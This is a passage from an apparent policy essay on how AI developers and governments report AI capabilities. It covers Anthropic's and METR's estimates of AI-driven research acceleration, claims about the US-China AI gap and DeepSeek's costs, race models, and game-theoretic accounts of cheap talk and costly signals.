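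Fortune reported that week that OpenAI called its policy ambiguously worded and said it required those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long periods. Indirect tests and the company's own experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led a benchmark of long autonomous tasks.

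OpenAI may have been right about what its policy meant. But a developer that can't measure an ability has poor grounds for ruling it out, and here OpenAI benefited from the lack of a good test. Some developers facing the same kind of doubt in 2025 had applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

An earlier dispute was about whether a model was advanced enough to need a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was "not a frontier model". Critics objected that the company was also advertising large improvements, and on one programming test GPT-4.1 had scored 54.6% against 33.2% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was less capable than its o3 model, which did have a system card. The reply is reasonable, since a weaker model is less likely to have new dangerous abilities. But OpenAI had described the same model quite differently to customers and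 to safety researchers.

### How a true report can come out too low

A developer can understate what a model can do, without faking any results, by testing it too few times. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.95¹⁰), while one who makes 60 attempts has only about a 5% chance. If neither saw a success, both could truthfully report that the model never succeeded, but the second tester's report would be much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task.

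In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) acknowledged that this light testing could not establish one and that it would have needed to develop more hard tasks. Relying partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic, it concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

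A model that did 90% of such a project, or finished all of it half the time, would still fit METR's description. METR explained what it had tested and what it hadn't, but a developer could repeat only the conclusion and leave readers thinking the model was little help with research.

Developers can also understate a model's capabilities through their choice of measure. On a general capability index, Anthropic's Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic disclosed both results. If it had disclosed only the first, it would have said nothing false, but readers would have missed the improvement most relevant to how quickly AI might speed up AI research.

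### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for that kind of speed-up. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in capabilities within one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

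In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which assessed its position as of 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the claim to investors in similar terms. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure improvement.

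Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

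The public statement was accurate, but 1.97 is only slightly below 2. At that pace, two years of normal progress takes one year and about six days. The estimate was also too uncertain for such a small difference to matter. If errors were equally likely in both directions, with a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate of 1.97 would leave a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but it would not be negligible.

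METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic intends as an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers working on the question leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

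METR had also criticised the previous report, from February. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. This made the model look slightly less useful, but miscounting a single answer seems more likely to be careless than deliberate. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of the work itself.

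### How METR measured the speed-up

METR published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied its models free for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

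The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Measure | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
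| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic staff, on their own work | About 12 times |

The 95% interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or assumptions, so the wider range better reflects what the benchmarks can prove. METR also based its overall judgement on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team supported a figure of about 2.

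The choice of models matters because outsiders never see some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace. Adding recent internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible, and raises the estimate from roughly 1.7 times, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9 times. In another system card, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at "at least" 1.5 times. If that figure measured the same thing as the private estimate from the summer, it was true but much less informative.

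The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 20% faster than that average, twice the average would be only 1.67 times the best stretch, well short of the threshold. METR warned that an unusually slow earlier period could make the later acceleration look too large.

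METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people now tried far more ideas because AI saved them a day or two of programming on each. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

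### Why staff can feel 12 times faster

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in the company's Slack chat, which staff answered with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. In its February review, METR had already cited its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even with a twelvefold gain for each person, progress may only double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes 1 unit, better methods must contribute 3, three times as much as before, to double the total from 2 to 4.

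Finding those methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then in the simple model Cotra uses, tripling output without more computing power takes nine times as much work (3²). Cotra's range is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

The match between ten and twelve is suggestive, but Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The calculation is more useful for showing how words like "faster" can mislead. A developer could impress investors by truthfully reporting what its staff said, or reassure regulators by reporting only the growth in its index scores.

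Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra wrote in a personal capacity on 6 November, concluding from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, was less definite. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press.

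### A threshold met by expectation

While METR was finishing its report, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Zinner compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed for investors. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecasts for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the abilities of its current models.

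In the same filing, Anthropic dropped an earlier sentence, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses one model and the filing also covers what the company expects next. Still, someone who read only the system card would have formed a lower estimate of Anthropic's capabilities than someone who read the filing.

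It makes sense for a safety policy to take expectations into account, because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research that produced it has finished, and a developer that waited for proof would act late. But a threshold that depends on forecasts gives the developer more discretion over when to announce that it has crossed it. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

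### Intent, caution and uncertainty

The August wording was in effect an understatement, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. A reader told only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have assumed 1.3 or 1.5, but Anthropic's own evidence pointed to almost exactly 2.

Anthropic had some reason to want a low number. It had recovered its two withdrawn models only two weeks before the report's assessment date, and a public claim that progress had doubled could have drawn more attention from governments and competitors. Anthropic also omitted from the public version the private version's concession that the true figure might be above 2.

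Several facts count against deliberate understatement. Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the 1.97 figure and METR's criticism, although Anthropic had the right to redact. Crossing the threshold would not have obliged the company to stop work. Its policy called mainly for closer records of AI development, better security, more testing of its models' behaviour, and further reports. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to boast about fast research, and by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that AI was increasingly building its own successors. Mowshowitz criticises many of the report's arguments but credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot of alarming information it could have withheld.

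Caution is a kinder explanation, but it can lead a developer to either understate or overstate what a model can do. A cautious scientist doesn't announce a doubling until the data establish it, while a cautious safety officer assumes that the model may have crossed the threshold until the data rule it out. Anthropic's public wording in August followed the scientist's rule, and its November filing was closer to the safety officer's.

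Honest uncertainty probably explains most of the August claim. Researchers at both organisations disagreed about the size and cause of the speed-up, and most of those involved doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic therefore had good reason not to claim a factor of 2, but its uncertainty didn't justify sounding more certain in public than in private. It could have written "about 2, possibly more" without claiming anything it didn't believe.

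## Claims by and about national AI programmes

Anthropic at least had all the evidence about its own progress. Anyone who says how far Chinese AI is behind American AI has to compare secret information from both countries, and most people who make such claims want something from a government, a customer or an investor.

Even the unit of comparison can favour one side. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. These figures are compatible. If the best American model scores 80 on a test and top scores are rising by one point a quarter, a Chinese model 3% behind scores 77.6 and needs about seven months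 to reach 80. China Daily, a state newspaper, used the measure that makes the gap look smaller.

### Executives who said China was losing ground

On 10 January 2026 several of China's leading AI researchers spoke at a summit in Beijing. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu thought China had only a slim chance of catching up with the US. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* put the chance at less than 20% "by their estimates".

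The abridged transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* shows more disagreement among the speakers than these reports suggest. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, did say that the gap "might still be widening", and he thought that China's success with open models had made people overconfident, because most American models are closed. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years, the only numerical probability in the transcript. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. But Tencent's Yao Shunyu called the probability of a Chinese company leading "quite high".

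Semafor cited an unnamed analyst who suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Washington had just agreed to sell to China. They had reason to lobby, because Chinese authorities had told companies not to buy a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, according to Brookings. The panel's moderator also ended by calling for more computing power. Later that month, MERICS reports, Beijing approved orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for some 400,000 H200s.

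The approval doesn't show that the speeches worked, because Semafor was already reporting that Beijing was about to grant it. Yao's optimism was also poor lobbying, and Tang, whose company had just gone public, had a reason to sound confident. Even if the executives were lobbying, their claims could be true. The orders for hundreds of thousands more chips are better evidence of a shortage than anything the executives said, because companies with enough chips would not place such orders.

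### Who gains from a strong Huawei

In February 2025 the founder of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, told Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about American export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that he also promised more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Huawei coordinates much of the state-backed push for self-sufficiency, so it gains when Beijing thinks the push is succeeding. But McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that, in the plan Huawei published that September, the chips due in 2026 had less processing power than the best one it already sold.

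Nvidia also gains if Washington thinks Huawei is strong. If Huawei can already supply China, a ban on Nvidia's chips only gives Huawei more customers. In April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that China was "right behind us". Washington had just blocked sales of the H20 to China, which led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion. According to McGuire, concern about Huawei was part of the reason the Trump administration agreed that December to allow H200 sales.

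McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, argues that Huawei is falling further behind. Even if Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, they would have provided only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. By 2027 the figure would be 2%. These assumptions are generous to Huawei, which strengthens his case. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, reached a similar figure of about 4% after Huawei had sped up its plans. Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's, even if Huang is right that its engineers are formidable.

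American officials also have a stake in estimates of China's chip output, because a low number suggests that US export controls are working. In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected the company to make 300,000 to 400,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000.

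These estimates may disagree partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into chips, but lacked the memory to turn most of them into finished chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had also illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Analysts have to decide whether a chip finished in China with Taiwanese silicon counts as Chinese output.

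The US government has been inconsistent about how capable Nvidia's H20 chip is. In August 2025 President Trump defended renewed H20 sales to China by calling the chip "obsolete", four months after his officials had blocked those sales. An official who wants to allow sales can describe Nvidia's chip as weak or Huawei as strong, while one who wants to restrict them can do the reverse.

### What American developers say about Chinese rivals

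In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead in AI "is not wide and is narrowing". In the same submission it asked the government to protect its right to train on copyrighted material, and a narrow lead made that request more persuasive. A year later Chan (2026), a scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that China's best models were still several months or more behind.

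Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Chinese developers allegedly used networks of disguised accounts. The accusation strengthens the case for stricter controls and lets American companies attribute a rival's success to copying. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the accusers hold the account records. Chan considers the campaigns serious but doubts they fully explain China's progress, since American researchers recognise real innovations in the methods Chinese laboratories publish.

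American officials may describe Chinese AI differently to different audiences. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* described officials urging allies to build on American AI just as cheap Chinese models were improving. Officials therefore have a reason to play down Chinese models abroad and to emphasise the threat from them when asking Congress for money.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

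In January 2025 many people came to believe that DeepSeek had built a leading AI model for less than $6 million. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical paper on its V3 model, published the month before. DeepSeek had used Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

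The figure was what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's official training. DeepSeek stated in the paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the cost of building a data centre. Much of the excitement was in any case about R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on V3.

Outsiders can roughly check DeepSeek's claim that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time. Training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have to do about 330 trillion calculations a second, a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. That is a normal level of efficiency, so the claim is plausible. The published weights confirm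 the number of parameters, but readers have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens.

DeepSeek also had a reason to hide any use of Nvidia's better H100 chips, which American law barred from China. CSIS finds strong evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s, because many of its techniques suit that chip's slower connections, but this doesn't prove that it used only H800s.

Many people mistakenly compared the rental cost of the final training run for one DeepSeek model with American companies' entire budgets. This comparison made DeepSeek famous worldwide and gave opponents of export controls an argument that the controls had failed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that others argued DeepSeek's success made the controls more necessary.

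People who wanted to dismiss DeepSeek could make the opposite mistake by treating its total spending on servers as the cost of V3. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the published figure, but a company can use its servers for years and for many projects. Western researchers have reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, so its efficiency was real. DeepSeek had explained what its published figure covered, so readers were mostly at fault for misreading it, though the company had little reason to correct them.

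### Two claims from late 2026

Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. TNW reported that the removal had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and that the previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not publish the model's weights.

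Moonshot's numbers could please both regulators, who could notice the reduction, and customers, who could see that the model still scored far higher than the last one. Chinese developers now have a reason to reassure regulators. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met leading developers to discuss possible export controls on their models, much as Washington had restricted Anthropic's.

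Anyone with the hardware can test whether Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 81%, and whether better elicitation or extra training restores the missing ability. But they can't check the 90.5% score without the version that Moonshot trained on the removed material. If that figure was too high, Moonshot gave up less ability than it appeared to.

Alibaba's claim is harder to test. "Rivals" could mean equal on a few benchmarks or in daily use, and outsiders can use the model only through a service Alibaba controls. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the weights of their best models private, so Alibaba's decision to do the same is not evidence that its model is weak. The claim is consistent with Lin's pessimism in January, because a company can match its rivals once and still lack the chips to keep up. But Alibaba was now addressing customers and investors, and a 20% chance would not have reassured them.

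### What false beliefs do to a race

A developer that wrongly thinks a rival is close behind may rush and neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, but it causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* towards the winner if a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers losing as bad as a disaster.

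With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

| Highest possible capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead (up to 1), so it takes big risks whenever its rival is close. But secrecy is sometimes more dangerous. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public.

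Teams in this model are never deceived, but the leader's rule shows what a successful bluff would do. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.8, leaving a 20% chance of disaster. If its rival convinces it that the lead is only 0.2, the leader lowers safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The rival gains nothing from the bluff because it still loses the race.

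If the lead really is 0.2 but the rival pretends to be 0.8 behind, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the rival can win with any level below 0.6. The chance of disaster is then about 40%, half what it would be if the leader knew the truth. In this example, exaggeration makes the race more dangerous, while feigned weakness makes it safer and lets the weaker team win. A leader that suspected the trick would sacrifice some safety to protect its lead.

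*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the team with the higher score doesn't always win. It wins more often when a parameter called decisiveness is higher. A team that scores 0.2 more than its rival wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88% of the time at a decisiveness of 10. Higher decisiveness usually makes disaster more likely, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

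In their model, publishing capabilities makes teams that are far apart in capability compete less, but makes closely matched teams cut more corners. Openness is safer than secrecy when luck matters a lot, but becomes more dangerous as luck matters less. In their main simulation, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6, where higher decisiveness means luck matters less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. They argue that Khrushchev's missile boasts backfired because the United States thought it was behind and raced to catch up. That fits the history, but the United States responded by building more missiles, which is not the same as building them less safely. The wartime atomic bomb project is a better example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay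 development for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the project's preference for speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Germany surrendered before the first nuclear test, so fear of a German bomb can't explain the decision to go ahead with the test.

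Both models take each team's information as given, so they can't explain when a state would choose to bluff. They also have each team choose its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Both can benefit from holding back, but restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness helps more in this model than in the one-shot models because each company can respond to what it sees.

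There is some experimental evidence that teams take more risks when they think they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Governments may not behave like people playing a simple game, but a state that wrongly believed it was losing would be similarly tempted to take risks.

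It is also unclear whether China is in the race that many Americans describe. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme would look the same from outside, so this is weak evidence. The paper also warns that China may feel forced to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

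### How far the missile-gap comparison holds

RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists an "artificial intelligence gap" among the modern successors to the missile gap. As with the missile gap, companies and officials who would benefit from an alarming estimate are helping to produce it. Bluffing may be easier now than it was then. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that other countries could spend heavily trying to copy something impossible. A false belief could also start a war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true.

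The missile gap is a poor comparison because the error was much larger. In 1960 the US Air Force forecast 50 times as many Soviet launchers as there turned out to be a year later. Nobody could be that wrong about China's released AI models, because anyone can download and test many of them, which Americans could not do with Soviet missiles. Even for chips, public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by only about a factor of two. The claims also follow a different pattern. Khrushchev boasted and Soviet censors hid the failures, but prominent Chinese researchers have said publicly that their country may be falling behind.

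Unreleased models are harder to assess than Soviet missiles were, because satellite photographs can't show what a model can do. A mistake about them could also be harder to undo. The United States could stop building missiles once it learned the truth, but a developer that had skipped safety tests to beat an imaginary rival might already have released a dangerous model.

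## Cheap talk and costly signals about AI capability

Most people will never test a developer's unreleased models, so they have to judge the models by what the developer says and does. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, and when an act that does require one is better evidence.

### What a biased speaker can credibly say

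In Fearon's bargaining game, A ignores whatever B announces, because B always wants to look as strong as possible. But many speakers want to exaggerate only a little. A developer that badly oversells a model will lose customers when the model disappoints them, so it may want them to think the model is only slightly better than it is. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such a speaker can convey through talk alone.

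Suppose a model's capability lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The audience hears the developer's report and estimates the capability. The audience's loss is the square of its error, while the developer's loss is the square of the distance between the audience's estimate and a point 0.1 above the true capability. If the true capability is 0.5, the developer wants the audience to estimate 0.6.

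The developer can't achieve this by reporting a number. If the audience took reports at face value, a developer at 0.5 would report 0.6. An audience that knew this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would report 0.7, and so on until the audience could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can still be believable. Suppose the developer says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the audience estimates the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.25 would like an estimate of 0.35. That is 0.20 from the low estimate and 0.30 from the high one, so it truthfully says "below 0.3". Lying would make the model look far better than the developer wants. The boundary has to be at 0.3 because that is where the two reports are equally good for the developer.

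The number of believable ranges depends on the bias:

| Developer's bias | Most informative reports it can credibly make | Cut in the audience's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Seven ranges, from 0.02 to 0.26 wide | 96% |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, above 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3, above 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | Below 0.1, above 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0% |

These are the best cases, since an audience that expects to learn nothing can always ignore every claim. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

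The ranges are widest in the direction the speaker exaggerates. "Above 0.3" covers 70% of the scale, so an investor learns little from it. If a developer instead wants a regulator to think its model is 0.1 *weaker* than it is, the boundary moves to 0.7, and "above 0.7" becomes the more precise report. An investor therefore learns most when a developer admits that its model is weak, and a regulator learns most when a developer admits that its model is powerful.

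Vagueness also hurts the developer on average. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 when it can only say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", but would be 0.010 if the audience always learned the exact truth. So a developer that doesn't yet know how good its next model will be has a reason to hire an auditor. It may regret this later if, for example, the model turns out to be at 0.55, because "above 0.3" would have produced exactly the estimate the developer wanted.

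### When exaggeration has a price

Lying usually has some downside for the liar, even if it is only the effort of making the figures look right. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models speakers who can lie but face a penalty for it. This case falls between cheap talk and theories in which speakers can withhold evidence but never falsify it. In the model, almost all speakers exaggerate, and the audience expects it.

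Suppose the developer with a bias of 0.1 also loses payoff equal to the square of its exaggeration. Over most of the scale, it then exaggerates by about 0.1. If its true capability is 0.5, it reports 0.6, and the audience subtracts 0.1 to get the right answer. The developer would do worse by reporting honestly, because the audience would take a report of 0.5 to mean 0.4.

The correction fails near the top of the scale because developers can't report more than 1. In this example, every developer above about 0.86 reports 1, so the audience can't tell them apart. If the penalty for lying were halved, the typical exaggeration would double to 0.2 and everyone above about 0.76 would report 1. Superlatives have the same problem. When several developers each call their model the world's most capable, a customer can infer only that each model is probably not bad.

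Most announcements mix costly signals with cheap talk. A developer might publish a test score that outsiders can check and also call the model "brilliant". *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) models speakers who use both. As the cost of misreporting falls, communication approaches pure cheap talk, so a test score that is easy to inflate deserves little more weight than the word "brilliant".

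### Signals that a weak developer would not send

A costly signal can be more credible than talk if it costs a liar more than an honest speaker. Suppose a developer gains 10 if its audience thinks it is strong, and that a signal such as finishing a hard project in public costs a strong developer 4 and a weak one 12. The strong developer would gain a net 6 by sending the signal, while the weak one would lose 2. Only the strong developer sends it, so the audience can believe it.

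If the signal cost both developers 4, both would send it and the audience would learn nothing. Spending a lot of money therefore doesn't prove capability by itself. A signal that costs both developers the same can still distinguish them if the strong one gains more from sending it. Suppose an advertising campaign costs 6 and the customers it attracts would earn a strong developer 10, but a weak one only 5 because its customers leave after trying the product. Only the strong developer would pay for the campaign.

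A false signal isn't worthwhile just because a company or government can afford it. A rich but weak developer would still lose 2 in the first example. But rich actors often have more to gain from looking strong, which is a more serious problem. If looking strong were worth 15 instead of 10, the weak developer would gain 3 by sending the signal. For a company worth $1 trillion, a claim that raises its share price by 1% is worth $10 billion to its shareholders, and few penalties for a false claim come close to that.

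A strong developer can respond by sending a bigger signal. If looking strong is worth 100 and the costs keep the same proportions, the signal must be at least 8.3 times as large to deter a weak developer from copying it, and sending it costs a strong developer 33. Low-cost signals that were convincing when AI companies were small may therefore mean little now.

### Ways to make a claim costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can *tie their hands*, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Or they can *sink costs*, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

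Many costly signals also strengthen the sender. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money but also improves a state's chance of winning, which makes it more willing to fight. Once his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Similarly, a lagging developer may buy AI chips both to look strong and to catch up. The purchase is good evidence of what the developer will be able to train, but weaker evidence that its current models are capable.

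In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET adds two further types and applies all four to AI. Its examples are mostly about intentions, but each type can also support a capability claim:

| Type | When the sender pays | One of CSET's examples | How it could support a capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Promising refunds if a model misses a stated standard |
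| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens | Building large testing facilities | Paying for a public trial on tasks that others choose |
| Installment cost | Repeatedly in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems | Letting outsiders test every new model |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it may recover the money | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily | Building a data centre that pays for itself only if the models sell |

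Offering refunds and building data centres distinguish strong developers from weak ones particularly well. A developer whose model works pays few refunds, and one whose models sell recovers the cost of its data centre. A public trial distinguishes them less well because it costs every developer the same, so only the result can show which are strong.

CSET warns that officials may misread signals when they lack the context to judge a technology. A signal can also harm its sender in unintended ways. When the American government promotes "democratic AI", for example, it can alienate partners who don't share its principles and invite charges of hypocrisy.

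### Rating the signals AI developers send

A reader can compare signals by asking what each would cost a developer whose claim was false.

| Signal | Cost if the claim is false | What it is good evidence of | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Little if it is vague; legal risk if it is specific | What the developer wants people to believe | Weak |
| Public demonstration | Embarrassment if someone exposes a trick | That the system did the task at least once | Moderate; strong if outsiders choose the task |
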